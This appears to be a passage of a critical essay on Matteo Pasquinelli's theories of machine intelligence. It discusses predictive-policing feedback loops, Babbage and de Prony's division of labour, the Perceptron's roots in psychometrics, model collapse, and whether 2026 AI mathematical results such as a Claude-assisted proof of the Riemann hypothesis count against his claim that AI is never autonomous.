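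| Rule for the second day | Patrols, north/south | Total record, north/south | Northside's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 50/50 | 110/90 | 55% |
| Follow the record in proportion | 60/40 | 120/80 | 60% |
| Send all patrols to the leading district | 100/0 | 160/40 | 80% |

The proportional rule keeps Northside's share of recorded incidents at 60 per cent permanently. The gap in recorded incidents still doubles, from 20 to 40, and an officer who looked only at the totals might take this as growing proof that Northside is worse. If the police send every patrol to the leading district, Northside's share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. All three rules start from the same biased record, but only the last makes it more biased.

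Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed that the proportional rule is less safe than this example suggests. They modelled two districts as red and black balls in an urn. A ball drawn at random determines where an officer goes that day, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When crime rates are equal, the proportion of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting mixture and on luck, so it doesn't come to reflect the equal rates. When the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the higher rate. This happens even if a visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, because visits to the second add balls slightly more often, and each added ball makes another visit there more likely.

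Ensign and colleagues found that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it. The reports help because they come in whether or not an officer is present. Their formula suggests that the reduction can be large. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and the reports are accurate, the 11 per cent district ends up with about 54 per cent of the visits and has 52 per cent of the crime.

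According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the police in New York, Pasquinelli's example, have used their own algorithms since 2013 and have said that the inputs include crime complaints and shootings. The loop is therefore probably weaker than in a system that learned mainly from arrests, if people in different districts are about equally willing to call the police.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. Feedback produced bias in both. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five of the eight settings, but it amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some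 settings, the drift was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. These results support Pasquinelli on amplification, but they fit poorly with the idea that the machine magnifies society's prejudices in particular. A feedback loop can magnify whatever imbalance the records happen to contain, even without machine learning.

A similar loop can arise when developers train language models on text generated by language models. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a small model on its own output. After two rounds, its score on one test of social bias had risen from 0.51 to 0.76. On a test of gender stereotypes, however, it selected the stereotyped sentence 58 per cent of the time at the start, 61 per cent after one round and 57 per cent after two.

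*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) goes further, arguing from earlier studies that models typically exaggerate the biases of the people and texts behind them. It also describes biases that probably did not come from the training data, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. Models are unlikely to have copied that preference from society, so "sociomorphic" seems to describe only part of what these systems do.

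### From social data to capital

Pasquinelli's claim about capital depends on accumulation, not on the biased patrol map, which the New York police, a public body, produced with software they wrote themselves. He writes that machine intelligence is replacing "a complex division of mental and manual labor" and gathering collective intelligence into data centres. Some Marxists use "cognitive capitalism" for an economy in which profit comes mainly from what people know and communicate. Pasquinelli thinks machine learning marks the final step from this to "computational capitalism", in which centralised machines hold that knowledge.

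The delivery firm with the formula of 5.9 minutes per kilometre is a small example. Its couriers found the short cuts, but the firm owns the formula and can use it to set their deadlines. The couriers still have their knowledge after the firm copies it, but they have lost the bargaining power of being the only ones who had it. Accumulating intelligence therefore differs from accumulating money, which one person loses when another receives it, but Pasquinelli does not address the difference.

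Pasquinelli traces the process back to the nineteenth-century factory and to Charles Babbage, who designed his Analytical Engine to absorb the division of mental labour. He quotes the historian Simon Schaffer, who noted that "intelligence" in Babbage's Britain meant both incoming signals and the capacity to interpret them. Schaffer argued that machines could look intelligent only if the workers who "surrounded and ran them" became invisible. Chatbot users today similarly see a fluent answer but not the people who labelled examples or rated earlier answers. Schaffer's argument helps explain why the public might credit the machine with the workers' intelligence, but it doesn't show how much of the owner's profit comes from those workers and how much from engineers, chips or a lack of competitors.

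### Encephalization and the return of the brain

In biology, encephalization is measurable. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which Harry Jerison developed in the late 1960s. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, gives the formula for mammals, with both masses in grams:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The denominator is the estimated brain mass of a typical mammal of that body size. For a 65 kg person, it is about 194 g, so a brain of 1,350 g gives a quotient of about 7. An average mammal scores 1, and Cairó gives 0.68 for a tiger. He considers the quotient a reasonable predictor of intelligence in mammals but points out that it does not account for neuron density or cortical thickness. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that the method has two flaws, either of which would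 invalidate it.

Pasquinelli uses "encephalization" in two senses, neither of which involves the biological ratio of brain to body. He first uses it for the formation of a mind, in his discussion of Simondon's readers. Some pages later, he calls capitalism "a process of encephalization", meaning the accumulation of human intelligence. This second sense also includes a transfer of knowledge from many people to a few owners, which has no counterpart in the biology, since an animal does not get a large brain by taking intelligence from other animals.

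Pasquinelli ends by arguing from etymology that capital, from the Latin *caput* ("head"), is a vast process of encephalization that keeps destroying and rebuilding "its own head". The derivation is sound, but it proves nothing about capital itself. "Cattle" comes from the same root, and "capital" entered finance as a name for the main sum of a loan, as distinct from the interest, a use that did not depend on any idea about brains.

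The ending also brings back the kind of metaphor that Pasquinelli spent half the essay rejecting. He objects to using the organism as a model for machines, but then describes capital as having a head. He could fairly defend the head as a description of where knowledge collects, rather than a theory of how anything works, if he did not also write that computation displaced the human subject "so that capital might think in its place". Directors, investors and engineers do the thinking, not capital, and crediting an impersonal system with a mind is close to what he calls animism in Californians. His claim still holds when stated plainly: a few companies own the machines that make the recorded conduct of very many people useful, and those people have little say in how the companies use it.

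The "abnormal" in the title also means something different from what it meant in 2015. In the anthology's introduction, Pasquinelli had looked for a "positive definition" of error and abnormality, drawing on Goldstein's idea that an organism can find new norms through breakdown. In 2016 he still praises Turing for accepting fallible machines, but the abnormality in data centres is mostly distortion. The collective body looks "grotesque" in the magnifying mirror, and the distortion leads to nothing better. Only capital still renews itself through breakdown, by destroying and rebuilding its own head. Pasquinelli does not remark that this gives capital the power of recovery Goldstein had found in his patients.

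### Sociomorphic "in a good way"

Pasquinelli wants machine intelligence to become "sociomorphic in a good way" rather than be abolished. He thinks data analysis has for the first time made visible the collective mind that Marx and Simondon could describe only in the abstract. He puts some hope in "data activism", the use of data mining for social justice, human rights and equal access to education and welfare. He admits that such uses are "easy to imagine but difficult to realize", and he describes none in detail.

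For example, at the New York conference, Frank Romo, an analyst with the campaign group Million Hoodies for Justice, discussed how communities could use predictive tools to monitor the government, including to predict where police violence will occur, according to NYU Law. These tools are subject to the same problem as predictions used to direct police patrols. If volunteers record incidents only where they already expect them, their map will confirm their expectations. Ensign and colleagues' remedy, adjusting the incidents that enter the model, would presumably help the activists as much as the police.

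More broadly, Pasquinelli proposes that researchers stop trying to build "the One Mind" and instead construct a "metastable collective intelligence" that stays open to change. A city might, for instance, keep both a police model of crime and a residents' model of policing, and require its council to account for any disagreements between them. Pasquinelli does not say who would run such an arrangement or settle its disputes. He thinks that researchers working on general AI lack the "basic ABCs of politics" and could learn from groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Some of these groups' work involves making institutions disclose information. In 2018, after the Brennan Center had taken them to court, New York's police released documents that named the three firms in their trial of prediction software.

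## From the essay to The Eye of the Master and after, 2017 to 2026

Pasquinelli's 2016 essay hardly explains how a neural network works. He explained this in *Machines that Morph Logic* (2017), an essay for the journal Glass Bead, and then spent several years on the history behind it.

### How a network gets its rules

In the 2017 essay, Pasquinelli describes each node of a network as a logic gate whose rule can change. For example, a node might receive two signals, each 0 or 1, and switch on when their sum reaches a threshold. It is an OR gate if the threshold is 1 and an AND gate if the threshold is 2. An engineer chooses the ANDs and ORs in a burglar alarm, but training a network adjusts the thresholds and the weight of each signal, so the training examples determine which rule a node applies. Pasquinelli describes this process as information turning into logic.

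The same arithmetic shows that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were right to claim, in 1969, that a single-layer network could not learn XOR, the rule "one or the other but not both". Pasquinelli writes that they were wrong. If either signal alone is strong enough to reach the threshold, the two together must reach it as well, but XOR requires the node to stay off in that case. Networks with more layers can learn the rule, as Pasquinelli goes on to say.

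Pasquinelli classes what neural networks do as statistical induction, which extends a pattern in known cases to new ones. The philosopher Charles Peirce contrasted this with "abduction", the invention of a hypothesis to explain the facts. Pasquinelli thinks networks can perform a weak form of abduction, such as medical diagnosis, but cannot discover scientific laws or invent metaphors, because they cannot get outside the categories in their training data. This claim is bolder and more testable than any in the 2016 essay. He also returns to a term he had dropped a year earlier, suggesting that "Augmented Intelligence" would be more precise than "Artificial Intelligence".

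The 2016 essay treats Hayek mainly as a theorist of prices, but Pasquinelli's *How to Make a Class* (2021) gives him a larger part. Its subject is Hayek's book on psychology, *The Sensory Order* (1952), which presents the nervous system as an instrument for classifying stimuli. Pasquinelli calls the book the first systematic treatise on connectionism, the approach to AI that uses neural networks. The psychologist Donald Hebb has at least as good a claim, since his *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) came earlier and proposed how connections between neurons grow stronger. Still, according to Tarnoff's *The Labor Theory of AI* (2025), Frank Rosenblatt acknowledged a debt to Hayek when he built his neural network, the Perceptron. Tarnoff also notes that Hayek is an awkward ancestor, because Pasquinelli argues that intelligence comes from the unplanned cooperation of many people, and Hayek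 could have said the same in defence of the free market.

### De Prony's clerks and Babbage's engine

The 2016 essay describes capital as a head that gathers up intelligence. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Pasquinelli instead argues that the design of machines comes from the people whose work the machines take over. He calls this the labour theory of automation and sums it up in a June 2024 article, *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*. On this theory, technology develops by capturing the form of the division of labour, not by "applying science from above" or through a genius's intuition. He finds versions of the theory in Adam Smith, Charles Babbage and Marx.

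His best case begins in the 1790s, when the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms. De Prony borrowed Smith's idea of dividing up the making of pins. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group prepared the work, and a large number of clerks did nothing but add and subtract. They could do this because of the method of differences, which a table of squares illustrates:

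| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2. To find the square after 25, a clerk adds 2 to the last difference, 9, to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. He doesn't need to multiply or know what a square is. Logarithms don't follow such a regular pattern, but a formula of this kind approximates them closely enough over a short stretch, and the mathematicians' job was to find it.

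Babbage saw that a machine could do the clerks' part. His Difference Engine was designed to hold each column of the table on a set of wheels and add one column to the next. Tarnoff, who reviewed the book for the *New York Review of Books*, dates the start of the design to 1819. The British government paid for the work but gave up in 1842, when Babbage had finished only a small prototype.

Babbage also noticed that dividing work makes it cheaper. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled worker at £30 an hour and eight need only a beginner at £12. The job costs £300 if the skilled worker does all of it, and £156 if the two workers divide it. The division therefore puts a price on each kind of skill and ranks the people who have it, and Pasquinelli thinks any machine built on the division preserves that ranking.

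The engine is good evidence that a division of labour can suggest a machine, since Babbage studied de Prony's scheme and said so, but it is much weaker evidence against "science from above". The clerks needed only addition because mathematicians had already worked out the method of differences, and the plan that Babbage mechanised came from the top of de Prony's hierarchy. A case in which the workers found the method themselves, as couriers find short cuts, would support the theory better.

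Machine learning may be such a case. Babbage had to study how people divided a task before he could design a machine for it. In the book's last chapter, which e-flux republished in December 2023, Pasquinelli argues that machine learning automates this step too, which he calls "the automation of automation". The delivery firm's formula fits his description, because the fitting procedure, rather than a manager, found the pattern in the couriers' work. This is probably the book's best idea. It keeps the 2016 claim that machines copy social relations and adds a mechanism that doesn't require capital to have a head.

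The general intellect still appears, but in a smaller role. As Rob Lucas explains in *Unlearning Machines* (New Left Review, 2024), Pasquinelli traces the idea to the socialist William Thompson, who in 1824 described how machines appropriate workers' knowledge. Marx later preferred to write about the "collective worker", which Pasquinelli attributes to the risk that praising knowledge would divide skilled workers from the rest.

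### The Perceptron and the measurement of minds

The second half of the book moves to the United States in the mid-twentieth century and argues that Rosenblatt's Perceptron drew on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities by tests. Charles Spearman had noticed that pupils who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and inferred a factor of "general intelligence". Later psychologists treated each person's scores as a point in a space of many dimensions and looked for the few directions that accounted for most of the variation. The Perceptron similarly treated a picture as a set of numbers, one from each of its 400 light sensors, and learned weights that separated one class of picture from another. The borrowing is plausible, because Rosenblatt had trained as a psychologist and his 1956 doctoral thesis had proposed a new technique for multivariate analysis.

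Pasquinelli goes further than saying that Rosenblatt borrowed from psychometrics. In the last chapter he writes that AI emerged from automating the psychometrics of labour and social behaviour "rather than from the quest to solve the 'enigma' of intelligence". But Rosenblatt wrote in 1961 that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model", in a passage that Pasquinelli quoted in 2017. Rosenblatt could have taken his mathematics from psychometrics and still have been trying to understand the brain. Lucas, who admires the book, finds its attempt to tie the Perceptron to the division of labour "less well-developed".

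Pasquinelli stretches the link further in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture he gave in London on 7 November 2025, where he presents bias in AI as a second, mechanised round of the discrimination that IQ tests once served. But a prejudice does not pass from one use of mathematics to another just because the mathematics is the same. Plant breeders, for example, use multivariate statistics to compare wheat. Pasquinelli gave a better explanation in 2017, when he wrote that face recognition failed on black people because developers had trained it on photographs of white people.

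### Analogy as hypothesis and as thesis

*Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (2024), in *Critical Inquiry*, raised a more general objection. Kohlbry expected a history from below to move from Babbage to particular workplaces and show how they shaped modern AI. Instead, he writes, the book's second part "privileges media histories" of connectionism. He adds that Pasquinelli "somewhat undercuts" his own criticism of histories from above by accepting that AI takes its form from neural networks. He thinks the chapters on Rosenblatt do not concretely explain how relations between workers and employers drive the development of machines.

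Pasquinelli replied crossly within two weeks. Kohlbry had remarked on the missing voices of those whom technology has "immiserated". Pasquinelli, who mentions his own working-class background, answered that he had written a history of how labour and technology produce knowledge, not an ethnography. He also accused Kohlbry of siding with "value-form" theory, which explains capitalist society by the forms of money and commodities. He thus addresses the remark about missing voices but leaves the complaint about the second part mostly unanswered.

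The June 2024 reply is more useful for a standard it sets. Pasquinelli complains that some theorists move from a likeness to a conclusion. Alfred Sohn-Rethel, for example, argued that abstract Greek philosophy shares a form with coined money because the two appeared together. Pasquinelli writes that thinking by analogy is common at the start of a hypothesis, "though usually not in the construction of a thesis". This standard is sensible, though the word "usually" allows exceptions.

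The end of the 2016 essay does not meet that standard, because it presents the likeness between capital and a growing brain as a conclusion and supports it with a Latin root. The likeness might have been useful as a hypothesis, since it suggests looking for cases in which workers lose bargaining power after a firm records what they know, but Pasquinelli did not go on to look for any.

The 2025 lecture is no better. In it, Pasquinelli asserts a "structural isomorphism between labour, automation, and commodity form", seventeen months after criticising another writer for positing an "isomorphic relation" between value and information. In mathematics, an isomorphism matches the parts of one structure to the parts of another in a way that preserves the relations between them. The Difference Engine comes close, because each addition by a clerk has a counterpart in the wheels. Pasquinelli offers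 no such matching for a language model. He observes that people's small tasks go into the model and small tasks come out, which is a reason to look for such a matching. Engineers have also used the same kind of network to predict the shapes of proteins, which have no division of labour in his sense.

He offers one quantity, suggesting that "vector capital", his name for the value form of AI, could be the ratio of a model's parameters to the size of its dataset. He calls this ratio an index of living knowledge turned into machine knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a ratio of 0.58. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, a ratio of 0.026. The smallest Llama 3.1 trained on a similar amount of text, but its ratio is about fifty times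 lower. The index falls as models train on more text, and it varies widely between models trained on about the same amount, so it is unclear what it measures.

### What the master can see

Tarnoff has two further objections. One is that employers came late to computing. Governments paid for the first electronic computers to break codes, aim artillery and design the hydrogen bomb, and the US Navy funded Rosenblatt hoping to detect enemy vessels. Pasquinelli has since acknowledged in a footnote to the lecture that he leaves out state-centred theories for lack of space, and he cites scholars who think war only accelerated existing technologies. That might be true of calculating machines in general, but someone would have to show it for the electronic computer.

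Tarnoff also objects to the title. A nineteenth-century factory brought workers under one roof, where the owner could watch them. The developers of a language model know how they trained it, but they cannot follow the calculations behind a particular answer. "Not even the master can see inside", Tarnoff writes. In 2017 Pasquinelli had been more confident that people could reverse-engineer the black box.

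The objection damages the metaphor more than the politics. A firm can use a scheduling program to cut someone's hours without understanding how the program works, and an opaque system may even suit the firm, since a courier cannot dispute a deadline that nobody can explain. But this means a firm can now control its workers without having the control over the machine that Babbage had when he knew what every wheel was for. Pasquinelli's theory concerns control over workers and has little to offer on control over the machine.

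### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Through all these revisions, Pasquinelli has kept the claim that AI is never autonomous. On his page for *The Eye of the Master*, he calls it "pure fantasy" to think that AI might become autonomous or "sentient", and in the lecture he says that automation of any form, AI included, "is never autonomous". "Autonomous" can mean that a system has feelings, that it acts without direction, or that it does not depend on human labour and data.

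The history of labour cannot show whether a machine could have feelings, because people have put both oxen and looms to work, though only oxen have feelings.

Events in 2026 count against Pasquinelli on whether AI can act without direction. That summer, staff at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its work, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a lesser result about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the request. It then searched 54 papers to check whether the result was already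 known, and recommended that a human number theorist review it. People chose the goal and judged the outcome, but nobody directed the work in between.

Independence from human labour and data is the meaning that matters most to Pasquinelli, and the answer depends on the system. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero relied on people for the rules, scoring, hardware and learning method, but it learned the board game Go without any human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It began with random moves. At each turn it searched through possible continuations, which usually gave a better move than its network would have picked alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself,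 it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, applied a related idea to a language model. In the purest version, R1-Zero, the developers gave a model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could mark. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the steps in the correct ones more likely. The training at this stage included no worked solutions, yet the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. People had still supplied the mass of text on which the model was first trained, as well as the problems and their answers. The finished R1 also learned from thousands of worked examples, because R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read.

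On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's statement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge recalls guiding the work to the right starting point, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) stresses this guidance in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone.

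The proof also drew on work by people who had no part in the project. It extends an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov and relies on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean that contains the formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others added that statement and the theory around it to the library. Such libraries also serve as training material, including for AlphaProof, another mathematical AI, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*. This is close to the process Pasquinelli describes, in which many people build up a common stock of knowledge and a company's machine uses it, although here the stock remains free to everyone.

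So all three systems depended on people, but in different ways. Pasquinelli says that AI needs living labour continuously, with "fresh data" to keep up with society. That is plausible for a chatbot that has to handle this year's slang, but false of AlphaGo Zero, which needed nothing from Go players beyond the rules. If he means only that every machine depends on earlier human work, he is right, but by that standard no mathematician is autonomous either, including Alpöge, who also learned from Stepanov.

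The proof is also evidence against the 2017 claim about invention. Alpöge says one of Claude's suggestions, the length of a certain chain of constructions, is enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A bold guess that the rest of the argument supports is roughly what Peirce meant by abduction. Pasquinelli could answer that Claude combined existing categories without creating new ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

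### Model collapse

In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli supports his view of dependence with a technical finding called model collapse, in which models get worse when they learn from the output of earlier models. Rare things disappear first and do not come back. For example, if a word makes up 1 per cent of a language, a sample of 100 words will miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A model trained only on a sample without the word never produces it, and neither does a model trained on that model's output.

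Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

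Pasquinelli infers from this that language models in use are "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse. The experiment does not support that, because in its severe form each generation's text replaces the last, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, so after twenty rounds it is twenty times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times (exactly π²/6) that first error. Their experiments with small language models were consistent with this.

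Mixing is not a complete safeguard. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed, also in simplified models, that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. Developers can limit the problem if they can tell good output from bad. R1-Zero, for example, improved by learning from its own answers because a program marked them first.

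Models have improved rather than declined since the lecture. Williams lists the results of a single half-year: AI solutions to the Erdős unit distance problem in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 706 significant results from OpenAI in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Models in general decline would not have produced them. But mathematics is the easiest field to check, and a proof doesn't show whether chatbots' prose is becoming more uniform, which is the first loss one would expect from model collapse.

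Pasquinelli's economic point holds up better. He argues that text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gains value because no chatbot can have written it. Tarnoff reports that AI companies have signed licensing deals with publishers, including Reuters and the Associated Press, so some owners of human writing already get paid for it, though most people who posted on the web do not. In the lecture, however, Pasquinelli calls model collapse "a tangible analogy and evidence for the crisis of automation". By his own rule of June 2024, the likeness alone cannot make it evidence.
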